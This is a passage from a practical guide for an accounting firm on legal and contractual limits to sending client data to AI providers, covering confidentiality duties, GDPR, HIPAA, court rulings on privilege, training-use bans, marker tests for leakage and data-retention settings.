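4. Choose a service that the firm has approved for that kind of data. Approval for tax letters doesn't extend to medical records.
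5. Record what the firm sent, to which service, from which account and on what authority.

If the firm can't complete a step, it should remove the protected part or keep the data on its own machines. Employees tend to start at the fourth step by asking whether a tool is approved, but the firm can't answer that until it has completed the first three.

### What the main duties require

**Professional confidentiality.** In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) told lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a "self-learning" tool, one that keeps learning from what users enter. The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* quotes the ABA's reason, which is that such a tool could improperly disclose one client's information even if only lawyers at the same firm use it. The accounting firm's classifier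 raises the same concern because it learns from many clients' cases and will be queried by staff who never worked on them.

The ABA also set a high standard for consent. According to the IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, the lawyer must tell the client why they want to use the tool, which kinds of information it will disclose and how others might use that information against the client. 2Civility, a site on professional conduct for lawyers, notes that standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough.

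JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding. It also cites the Florida Bar, which recommends getting consent before sending confidential information to any third party's program, whether or not the program learns from it.

None of this binds accountants, who have their own rules. In the United States, section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a tax preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose information a client supplied for a tax return, unless the regulations or the client's consent allow it. The regulations permit some disclosures to contractors inside the country but are stricter about sending data abroad. A US firm therefore has to know where the AI provider's servers are before it sends a tax letter.

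**European data protection.** The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) has applied since May 2018, and the UK keeps its own amended version. Both distinguish a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When the firm advises a client on tax, it is usually a controller, and the model provider is its processor.

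Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of proper protection (Fieldfisher, *Article 28*). The two must also have a contract that sets out, among other things, the purpose and duration of the processing, the types of data and the categories of people concerned (Perkins Coie, *GDPR Article 28 Checklist*, 2018). The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions unless the law requires otherwise. European regulators, cited by the Romanian data protection authority ANSPDCP, note that a contract can't override the law, so even a well-drafted one can't rule out compulsory disclosure.

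Article 28 doesn't require the client's consent, though the firm still needs a lawful basis for using the data. But when the firm runs payroll for a business client, it is usually the processor and may not bring in a model provider without the client's written authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the firm must still tell the client before adding any new processor.

**Health records.** Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, accounting work can make a firm a "business associate" of a doctor or hospital. If a medical practice gives the firm patient billing records, the practice needs a business associate agreement with the firm, and the firm needs a similar agreement with any provider that processes the records. These agreements set out the permitted uses, require safeguards and breach reporting, and require the records to be returned or destroyed at the end where feasible. The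 firm can't allow the provider more than the practice allowed the firm. HIPAA doesn't cover a medical receipt that an individual client sends to support a deduction, but the firm's other duties still apply.

**Government data.** In memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), the White House budget office told US federal agencies to bar AI suppliers, by contract, from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. An accounting firm would therefore meet this rule as a clause in a federal contract, and should read that clause before sending the agency's data to anyone.

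**The EU AI Act.** Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. This requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU institutions have since moved to postpone the date to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so anyone building such a system should check the current official text.

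The firm's classifier is probably not high-risk under the Act, but it could become so if the firm began using it to judge individuals' creditworthiness. Either way, the article concerns how secure a system is and doesn't authorise anyone to send it client data.

### Privilege and public chatbots

Clients in tax disputes often share papers with both a lawyer and an accountant. In the US, attorney-client privilege may cover those papers if they are confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and work-product protection may cover them if they were prepared for litigation. In 2026 several courts considered whether typing information into a chatbot forfeits either protection.

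Bradley Heppner, a company executive, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of a fraud investigation. His lawyers hadn't asked him to, though he later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents.

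Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the claim of privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time let the company train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He rejected the work-product claim because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

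Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns that commentators overstated the decision when they wrote that using AI automatically waives privilege. The opinion partly supports this, since Rakoff relied on the privacy policy, not merely on another company's involvement. He also left open whether Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told Heppner to use it. But Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if Heppner typed in privileged information from his lawyers, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have with any other third party.

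The point about agents matters especially to accountants. Rakoff cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeal decision that extended privilege to an accountant helping a law firm's client communicate with the lawyers. If an accounting firm works for a lawyer on those terms, its files may be privileged, and an employee who pastes them into a public chatbot could let the other side argue that the privilege is lost.

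Other courts have been more protective of work product. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, the magistrate judge Anthony Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over material about her use of AI. He reasoned that a person waives work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and that chatbots are "tools, not persons". The defendants had also filed their request too late, so Patti could have refused it without deciding the work-product question. He cited earlier decisions under which voluntary disclosure to a third party does waive attorney-client privilege, so his order does little to help someone who typed a lawyer's advice into a chatbot.

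In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Colorado magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) also protected the work product of a man representing himself. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case about a defendant who had a lawyer and acted without him. In June, in a case involving a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court went further and expressly rejected Rakoff's reasoning, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker lists a New York state decision, *Assini v. Hayward*, on the same side.

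Litigants who kept their prompts private still had to disclose other information. Dominguez Braswell ordered the plaintiff to name every AI tool he had used with his opponent's confidential information. Dorfman ordered the plaintiff to tell the defendants which materials exchanged in the case it had shared with ChatGPT, and to produce some pages that were not work product. A firm that keeps the record described in the fifth step could answer such an order in an afternoon.

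These are all trial-level decisions, which other courts need not follow. Jones Walker observes that neither *Heppner* nor *Warner* involved the situation that matters most to practitioners, in which a lawyer directs a client to use a business service with confidentiality terms. Until a court rules on that situation, the firm should send a lawyer's papers to a model only on the lawyer's written direction.

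### Trade secrets

In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a trade secret claim in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, had accused OpenAI of taking "protocols and frameworks" that she developed in conversations with ChatGPT. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Trinidad didn't allege any such measures, and she had given the information to a company that was under no obligation to keep it confidential. EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, notes that she may not file the claim again.

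Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. The court answered that ownership was irrelevant because the legal test was whether the information was secret. She also called the terms unfair, but the court held that she disclosed the information by accepting them, whether or not they were enforceable as a contract.

The ruling doesn't establish that every use of AI destroys a trade secret. The court ruled on the complaint alone, without evidence, and the complaint described no precautions. Its reasoning also depends on OpenAI owing Trinidad no duty of confidentiality. A business contract imposing that duty would remove this premise, though the court had no reason to consider such a contract.

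The accounting firm handles secrets that belong to its clients. If an employee pastes a manufacturer's unpublished cost formula into a personal chatbot account, the manufacturer may have to defend its secret in court by showing that it took reasonable precautions, which presumably included trusting its accountants to keep the formula confidential.

### What makes a service acceptable

Dominguez Braswell's order in *Morgan* also offers a practical test for the fourth step. She allowed the parties to put confidential information into an AI service only if a contract

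- forbids the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids disclosure to third parties unless it is essential to delivering the service, and binds those parties to equally strong terms;
- lets the customer have the information deleted on request.

The party using the service must keep written documentation of these protections. She rejected a proposal to allow any "secure, closed-circuit environment" because it covered break-ins but did not adequately address what the provider itself might do with the data. She acknowledged that her terms would rule out most free and cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

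The order governs one lawsuit, but the firm could apply the test to all client data and add whatever a particular duty requires, such as a business associate agreement. It should also check each court order separately. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* reports that in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas barred publicly accessible AI tools for all material exchanged in the case, even documents that weren't confidential.

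### Staff who use their own accounts

An employee who pastes a letter into a personal account skips all five steps. The firm has no contract covering the data, can't delete it and may never learn that it was sent. Heppner and Trinidad lost partly because of the terms they had accepted as individual users, and business terms often differ.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools. The survey relied on what people were willing to admit and is almost two years old.

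The security company Netskope measures use from its customers' network traffic instead. In early 2026 it reported that the share of generative AI users who used personal accounts had fallen within a year from about three-quarters to just under half, while the share using accounts managed by their employer had risen from about a quarter to about 60%. This fits the idea that people switch when they get an approved tool, but many of Netskope's customers were probably also blocking personal accounts, which its software can do. The figures can't separate the two effects.

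Neither source directly compares a ban with an approved tool. An employee can get around a ban by photographing a letter with a phone, and the firm's network will record nothing. Blocked requests may then fall to zero while the leak continues. An approved tool removes most of the reason to do this, provided it is about as good as the one the employee has at home. Even so, a large minority kept using personal accounts, according to Netskope's figures.

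The accounting firm should therefore give staff an approved service first, then block personal accounts on work computers. It should also tell them that anyone who promptly reports their own mistake won't be punished. A same-day report may allow the firm to delete the conversation and warn the client, but few employees will report mistakes if the first person to do so is fired.

### Sorting the firm's files

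The table applies the five steps to what the firm holds. It assumes clients in both the United States and Europe.

| Data | Duty | Permission | Service | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tax rates, blank templates | None to a client | None | Any the firm allows | None |
| A client's tax letter | Professional confidentiality, tax-preparer law, GDPR where it applies | A legal exception or the client's specific consent | Approved business service in a permitted country | Client, date, service and legal basis |
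| Payroll for a client's employees | GDPR, with the firm as processor | The client's written authorisation | Provider covered by that authorisation | The authorisation and any notice of changes |
| Patient billing records from a medical practice | HIPAA | The practice's agreement with the firm | Provider that has signed a business associate agreement | Both agreements |
| Papers from a client's lawyer | Privilege, work product | The lawyer's written direction | One the lawyer has accepted | The direction and a list of papers sent |
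| Papers under a court's protective order | The order | The order's terms, or consent from the party that marked them confidential | One that meets the order's terms | Contract terms and a list of papers sent |
| A client's unpublished formulas or plans | Confidentiality agreement, trade-secret law | The client's consent, unless the agreement allows it | One with a written duty of confidentiality | The agreement and who had access |
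| Non-public data from a government contract | The contract | Whatever the contract requires, with explicit consent for training | One the contract allows | The clause and any consent |
| Past cases for the classifier | Every duty attached to each case | Permission for training as well as for the original work | One approved for fine-tuning | Which cases trained which version |

Most of the 12,000 files contain more than one of these. A restaurant owner's file might hold tax letters, staff payroll and a lawyer's memo about a dispute with the landlord. If the assistant searches the whole file, its prompt could include all three, and the firm would have to meet the duties that apply to each.

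Documents are easier to label as they arrive. The employee who files a document chooses its row in the table, and the search software leaves out any passage whose label doesn't match the service in use. This check belongs in ordinary code, like the check on email addresses. Unlabeled documents should stay out of prompts until someone has looked at them. For existing files, the firm can start with the clients who have lawyers, medical practices or government contracts, where a mistake is likely to be most serious.

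The past cases are the hardest to clear for training. Clients gave the firm those papers so that it could handle their taxes, and few will have agreed to let a model learn from them. Some clients have since left, but under the ABA's rules a lawyer's duty of confidentiality continues after a client leaves, as 2Civility notes, and an accounting firm should assume that its own duty does too. The firm can write to current clients and explain the classifier in the detail that Opinion 512 calls for. If a client doesn't reply, the firm should keep that client's cases out of the training set, even if that leaves far fewer than 10,000.

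## Writing and checking a ban on training use

A client who won't let the firm train its classifier on their case is unlikely to want the provider to train its models on it. Large providers promise most business customers that they won't train on their content by default. The firm gets this promise only if its staff use the products it covers, and the amount of protection depends on how the contract defines a few words.

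### What the providers train on by default

The table compares the defaults in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*; Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Is my data used for model training?*; Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, an older 2024 version of those terms, and the terms for *Gemini Enterprise*; and a notice from GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code.

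| Service | Trains by default? | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex for individuals | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may still use conversations that the user rates |
| ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI API | No | The customer can opt in |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user opts out | Anthropic still uses rated conversations and those flagged for safety review |
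| Claude for Work, Anthropic API | No | Anthropic may use rated conversations, and the customer can opt in |
| Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, under the 2024 terms | Paid terms apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
| Gemini API, paid | No | The project must have an active billing account |
| Gemini Enterprise Starter Edition | Yes, unless the user opts out | Human reviewers may read content |
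| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | Excludes work in repositories that an enterprise owns |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | |

A product's name is a poor guide to whether it is suitable for confidential data. The Starter Edition has "Enterprise" in its name, but Google warns its users not to submit confidential or personal information.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has by default trained on what individuals type into Copilot, its programming assistant, and on the surrounding code. GitHub excludes private repositories "at rest", but it can train on code that Copilot processes from them while someone is working. If a freelance programmer with a personal plan tests the accounting firm's software on real letters, parts of those letters could end up in the training data. In response to GitHub's change, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot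 Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal plans for the university's code unless training is off and the user has written approval.

*GitHub Copilot's new policy for AI training is a governance wake-up call* (GitLab, 2026) argues that regulated organisations need a commitment on training use that doesn't vary by plan. GitLab competes with GitHub and has an interest in making this argument, but the argument still applies to the firm, which can't easily see which plan a freelancer uses.

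Other defaults have changed too. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not train on consumers' conversations by default. By October 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms allowed this unless the user opted out. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded a 27 March change to Google's consumer Gemini policy that lets Google train on chats users import from other AI services. An employee who moves an old chat history into a personal Gemini account could expose the same client letter to a second company.

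Feedback buttons are the easiest exception to trigger. An accountant who clicks "thumbs down" on a bad summary may send the provider the whole conversation, including the letter. On its commercial products, Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them after removing the user and customer IDs, but this doesn't remove a client's name from the letter. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch the button off for everyone, and the firm should do so before staff start using the service.

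An administrator can also opt the whole organisation in. OpenAI lets API customers share their inputs and outputs through a setting for one project or for all of them. Anthropic has a similar setting for its Development Partner Program. The contract should make consent valid only with the signature of a named partner at the firm, so that one click by an administrator isn't enough.

### Which data the ban covers

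Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a short ban: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 limits its use of customer content to providing the service, obeying the law, enforcing its policies and preventing abuse. OpenAI needs the customer's explicit agreement to develop or improve its services with that content. ConductAtlas found the same wording in July 2026. It reports that the current agreement is dated 1 January 2026, so the firm should check every other clause of the May 2025 version against the current agreement.

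Both companies define customer content as inputs plus outputs. A tax letter and its summary clearly qualify, but some other material may not:

- **Vectors.** These can reveal the text they came from, but the provider computes them, so they are neither something the firm sent nor a response to a request.
- **Corrections.** If an accountant fixes a summary inside the provider's software, the provider could treat the corrected version as feedback. OpenAI may use feedback without restriction, and its definition doesn't settle whether the conversation around a comment is part of it.
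- **Hidden reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps that the customer never receives. These can repeat a client's income and tax number, but it is unclear whether text that nobody receives counts as output.

Customers have raised the last point with providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* summarises a September 2026 report by The Information about the telecoms company C Spire. C Spire's contracts bar OpenAI and Anthropic from training on its data but let both collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this includes which applications the models connect to, and worries that it may also include what the models do between responses. OpenAI says it does not train on such "chain-of-thought" data. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its usage data and does not train models on it. C Spire still finds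 both explanations unclear, and the report gives no evidence that either company broke its contract.

Usage data, or metadata, describes a request without being its content. Google's 2024 terms for the paid Gemini API exclude it from the promise covering prompts and responses, and list examples such as token counts, safety filter triggers, error reports and IP addresses. Token counts reveal little about a client, but an error report might contain a file name such as "Smith fraud investigation". If a contract allows the use of "usage data" without defining it, the provider can decide what that includes. The firm should ask for a list of fields and allow their use only for billing, security and keeping the service running.

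De-identified data leaves a bigger gap. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, describes a manufacturer whose supplier removes every name and serial number from 20 years of failure records. The supplier's system can still learn which warning signs matter, and the supplier can sell that knowledge to the manufacturer's competitors. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" because no document leaves. A model trained on the firm's 10,000 past cases could similarly learn which deductions the tax office challenges and which replies succeed, even if every client's name were removed.

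Such data has a market price. Google proposed to buy the business data of Spirit Airlines for $10 million. Brown notes that the data reportedly includes years of internal communications and operational records with identifying details removed, and that Google has mentioned AI training as a possible use. The deal does not breach a no-training clause, because the owner of the data is selling it. But an airline's internal emails also contain what its suppliers and advisers wrote. A client of the accounting firm could sell the firm's emailed advice in the same way, and no contract with a model provider would prevent it.

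The main agreement has to protect unpublished cost formulas and properly anonymised cases, because a data processing addendum, the contract that data protection law requires, doesn't cover them. OpenAI's addendum, for example, covers only personal data (OpenAI, 2025).

### Which uses it forbids

A ban on "training" also doesn't obviously cover evaluation, since OpenAI lists the two separately when it describes what it does with shared data. A provider could use the firm's letters to compare two versions of a model and release the one that summarises them better. No weights change during the comparison, but the letters still influence the product, and the provider's staff may read them.

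Distillation means training one model on another's responses. A ban that covers only the customer's inputs would permit it, even though a model's summary of a letter contains much of the letter's content. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans also cover outputs, which closes this gap.

A training ban is harder to apply to safety classifiers, the smaller models that flag abuse, which providers train on examples. OpenAI's agreement permits it to use customer content to prevent abuse but not to improve its services, and training a classifier could count as either. The firm can let the provider check its requests for abuse, subject to the storage terms covered next, but refuse to let it train classifiers on those requests.

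The wording should also cover every product. OpenAI defines "the Services" as its business services, so a ban on using customer content to improve "the Services" might not cover its consumer products. Its agreement avoids this problem by first limiting all use of customer content to the four listed purposes. This structure is better for any clause because the drafters don't have to predict each new way of using data.

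The ban needs an exception for fine-tuning the firm's own classifier. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow training on a customer's examples, but only for that customer's use of the fine-tuning service.

### Suppliers, new terms and new owners

A promise from the provider may not bind the companies it works with. OpenAI promises to impose comparable data protection duties on its subcontractors and to remain liable for them. A customer has 30 days to object to a new subcontractor. If the two sides can't agree, either may end the affected service, so an objection carries little weight unless the customer has another provider ready.

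When a customer chooses to connect another company's app, the data sent to it falls under that company's terms, and OpenAI is not responsible for it afterwards, according to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026). The business agreement also doesn't apply to OpenAI Academy, OpenAI's free learning site, even when an employee signs in with a work account. If an employee pasted a real letter into an exercise there, the no-training clause would not cover it.

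Providers can change standard terms without the customer's signature. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them and don't apply retroactively. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes that it judges material, except where the law requires faster action. It treats continued use as acceptance, but under its May 2025 agreement, most updates don't apply to an order form that both sides have signed. A signed order therefore protects the firm better than clicking "I agree", at least until the firm renews the order or starts using a new feature.

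A sale of the provider raises similar problems. Both contracts let the provider transfer the agreement without the customer's consent to a buyer of substantially all its business, though OpenAI must give 30 days' notice. The buyer takes over the provider's duties as well as its rights, but it may have different security and owners and a stronger interest in the data.

A bankrupt AI provider may try to sell its users' data. Character.AI, an AI companion service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that user data would move with the service, except the accounts and data of users under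 18. Most Character.AI users had consumer accounts, and a business contract could give the firm stronger rights. But a bankrupt US company can ask the court for permission to abandon a contract, which may leave the customer with little more than a claim for money alongside other creditors. Prompt deletion is safer because it leaves no data to sell.

The clause must also outlast the contract. OpenAI's May 2025 list of sections that survive termination omits those on customer content and confidentiality. OpenAI must delete the content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions, but that doesn't help if a copy is already in a training set. Anthropic's confidentiality terms do remain in force after termination.

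### Audit and damages

Most audits that providers offer are about security. OpenAI supplies a report on its security controls once a year on request. Its data processing addendum also allows a yearly inspection at the customer's expense where data protection law requires it, but often lets OpenAI provide a summary instead. A provider could train on client letters and still pass a security audit if it protected the training set well. The firm should ask for a yearly statement, signed by a senior officer, that lists the sources of customer-derived training data and describes how the provider tests that data from excluded accounts stays out of training.

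Suppose the firm pays $30,000 a year and the provider trains on its client files by mistake. Both contracts generally cap liability at the previous 12 months' fees, so the firm could recover at most $30,000, or $2.50 for each of its 12,000 clients. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's contract also excludes lost profits, even for a breach of confidentiality, while OpenAI's allows claims for lost profits after such a breach, subject to the cap.

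The firm could even end up paying the provider, because both contracts require the customer to cover certain claims that third parties bring against the provider over content the customer sent. Anthropic makes an exception for claims that arise from its own breach of the agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity clause has no such exception, so the firm should ask for one.

The firm's lawyer could start from a clause like this:

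> The provider will use Customer Data only to deliver the service to the customer, check for abuse and comply with the law. It will not use Customer Data to train, fine-tune, distil, evaluate or otherwise develop any model, classifier or product. Customer Data includes prompts, files, responses, hidden reasoning, corrections and rated conversations, and anything derived from them, including vectors and de-identified or aggregated data. It excludes the usage fields listed in Schedule 1, which the provider may use only for billing, security and operations. The provider may fine-tune models on Customer Data at the customer's written request, for the customer's use alone. These terms bind subcontractors and successors, prevail over all other terms, survive termination and change only by a document that both parties have signed.

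Schedules to the contract would cover audits, notice of a breach and damages, including a higher cap on damages. A large provider may refuse to negotiate any of this with a firm that spends $30,000 a year. The firm can still ask for written answers about vectors, reasoning and evaluation, and keep its most sensitive files away from a provider that won't answer.

### Could the firm detect a breach?

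The firm can't see a provider's training data, but it can plant marker records containing invented details that exist nowhere else. If a later model reproduces one of these details, the detail probably reached the training data.

1. The firm generates 1,000 random ten-digit reference numbers and picks one at random. It gives its lawyer a dated, sealed copy of the full list and the choice.
2. It puts the chosen number in several differently worded letters about an invented client and sends them through the service as ordinary requests. It keeps the other 999 numbers offline, and keeps the invented client out of its real file search.
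3. When the provider releases a new model, a tester with a fresh account gives it the words that came before the number. The account must have no memory, web search or access to the firm's files.

A model that had never seen the number would have a one in 10 billion chance of guessing it on each attempt. Even after 10,000 attempts, the chance of a match would be about one in a million. If the service reveals the probability the model assigns to a text, the tester can also compare the planted number with the 999 others. The planted number would rank as the most likely by chance only once in 1,000 tests.

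A match doesn't show how the number got there. An employee might have pasted the letter into a personal account, or a gateway might have sold its logs. The firm should therefore give each route a single marker of its own. If a marker sent only through the gateway turns up, either the gateway or the provider could be responsible, so the firm also needs to send a different marker directly to the provider.

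Failing to extract a marker is very weak evidence that the provider didn't train on the firm's data. In Noor and colleagues' main experiments, the highest extraction rate for details that appeared only once in the training data was 0.8%. At that rate, the firm would need about 370 separate markers for a 95% chance of extracting at least one. A provider's model learns from far more text, so the true rate could be much lower. Repeating a marker makes extraction more likely, but providers remove duplicates. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, which might delete an invented tax number and keep the rest of the letter. An odd but harmless phrase may therefore work better than anything that looks like an identifier.

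Marker tests also can't detect that a provider used the letters only for evaluation or trained a model on a reworded version. OpenAI's agreement bars customers from extracting data except as the services permit, so a marker test may breach it. The firm should get permission for these tests in the contract.

### Two disputes over unpublished research

Ideas are much harder to trace than numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science reports the dispute in *Why would you ruin your career?*

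The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing method. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

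In cases like these, an idea could reach a provider's result through training, through staff who read stored conversations, or through colleagues who talk. The provider could also have found it independently. The published result might look the same in every case, and a marker wouldn't help because a proof or a discovery doesn't carry its author's wording. A clause that forbids only training would not cover Buckmaster's main complaint, which isn't about training. The draft clause therefore limits every use of the data.

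Better evidence would come from dated records of what went into each training run, logs of who opened stored conversations, and the agents' working notes. The provider holds nearly all of these. OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidentiality terms also exclude information the provider developed independently, and a customer would find it hard to disprove a claim of independent development. The firm could ask for a term requiring the provider to preserve its records after a credible complaint and show them to a neutral expert. It should keep its dated drafts and a record of which account it used, since the outcome may depend on whether consumer or business terms applied.

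### Orders to delete a model

If a provider has trained a model on client letters, neither deleting the letters nor using unlearning methods reliably removes their influence from the model. A full remedy means withdrawing the model or retraining it without the letters.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos after users deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, along with some of the photos and the face data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

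FTC staff warned in January 2024 that companies hosting AI models must keep their promises about customers' data, including promises made in marketing. But only the agency can bring such a case, and the accounting firm can only complain to it. A provider would fight much harder to keep an expensive general-purpose model than a photo app would to keep its face-recognition model. The agency would also need evidence that the provider trained on the data.

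The firm should therefore ask for remedies that a provider might accept, such as prompt notice, removal of the data from future training sets, a block on outputs that contain it, and retraining where the affected model is small. The contract should also let the firm seek a court order quickly, because the standard terms require arbitration for most disputes. Anthropic's terms allow such requests. OpenAI's May 2025 exception to arbitration covers unauthorised use of its services and infringement of intellectual property, but it may not cover misuse of a client's letter.

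### When to allow some training

A complete ban can make a product worse for the customer. An article on Mondaq, which publishes legal guidance, gives the example of security companies that learn from attacks on all their customers. Detecting a threat at one company helps protect the others, and some products can't work without combining customers' data. Brown's objection to shared learning is weak here, because the accounting firm loses nothing when a competitor's email filter learns to recognise the same phishing message.

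The article also argues for training on corrections, routine workflows and text meant for the public. A supplier might learn how invoices move through an approval process without learning the prices on them. Security suppliers increasingly add chatbots to their products, and a customer can refuse to let its data train the chatbot but allow its use for threat detection training.

The firm could let its email filter learn from malicious links, sender addresses and attachments that contain malware. The contract should list those items, limit training to threat detection and let the firm withdraw permission for future data. It should exclude the body of any message from training unless an employee has checked it, because a criminal who takes over a client's mailbox may reply to genuine emails and quote them in full. If an item contains client data, the firm still needs any permission required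 by the rules covering that data.

If the firm wants better summaries of tax letters, it can invent letters with the same awkward features as the real ones and share those instead. OpenAI's project-level setting allows this, provided the project has no access to the real files.

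## Setting how long the provider keeps data and who can read it

A provider that promises not to train on the firm's letters can still store them. OpenAI's documentation on data controls lists 28 API functions. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data sent to any of them, but only 13 qualify for zero data retention, under which OpenAI promises not to store prompts or responses after processing a request. With the other 15, OpenAI can keep what the firm sends until the firm deletes it. Until then, a thief could steal the data or a court could demand it.

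### What OpenAI keeps by default

OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it to or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Application state is the data a function must save to work, such as an uploaded file or the earlier part of a conversation. Logs and application state have separate time limits, so a letter can be deleted from one and remain in the other.

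Customers can apply for two stricter settings, both of which keep customer content out of the logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets functions save application state. Under zero data retention, OpenAI ignores any instruction from the customer's software to save a response. The firm would use the Responses function for its summaries, and Responses saves response data for at least 30 days by default. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, a programmer who forgot to turn off saving would leave each summary on OpenAI's servers for at least that long.

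Zero data retention has exceptions even for functions that qualify:

- OpenAI still keeps suspected child sexual abuse images, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.
- Cached computation can still last for up to 24 hours. On newer models the firm can set a minimum lifetime for the cache, but this doesn't shorten the maximum. The cached numbers come from the letter, so the firm should treat them as client data.
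- A response generated in the background stays on disk for about 10 minutes, and a spoken one stays for an hour.
- Outside tools still follow their own retention policies.
- Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw a model from zero data retention for a particular customer and keep the requests that it flags for staff review.

### The firm's projects under zero data retention

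The table assumes that OpenAI has approved the firm for zero data retention and that the firm has turned it on.

| What the firm does | Function | Qualifies? | What OpenAI may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a letter's text for a summary | Responses | Yes | Cached computation, for up to 24 hours |
| Uploads the letter as a reusable file | Files | No | The file, until the firm deletes it |
| Submits a night's letters as one job | Batches | No | The job's data, until the firm deletes it |
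| Lets accountants resume a saved conversation | Conversations | No | The conversation, until the firm deletes it |
| Computes vectors for an index on its own machines | Embeddings | Yes | No application state |
| Keeps its file search on OpenAI's servers | Vector stores | No | The indexed material, until 30 days after the firm deletes it |
| Fine-tunes its classifier | Fine-tuning | No | The job's data, until the firm deletes it |

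Zero data retention works well for the letter summaries. It works for the file search only if the firm keeps the index itself, has OpenAI compute the vectors, and sends the best-matching passages in each prompt. If the firm uses OpenAI's hosted search instead, OpenAI stores the data indefinitely unless someone deletes it.

Suppose the accountants then ask to continue yesterday's conversation. A programmer switches the software from Responses to Conversations, and OpenAI then keeps every letter they discuss until someone deletes it. The zero-retention setting is still on, but it doesn't cover Conversations. An administrator can also turn the setting off for a single project, so someone testing a new feature could send real letters under the default terms.

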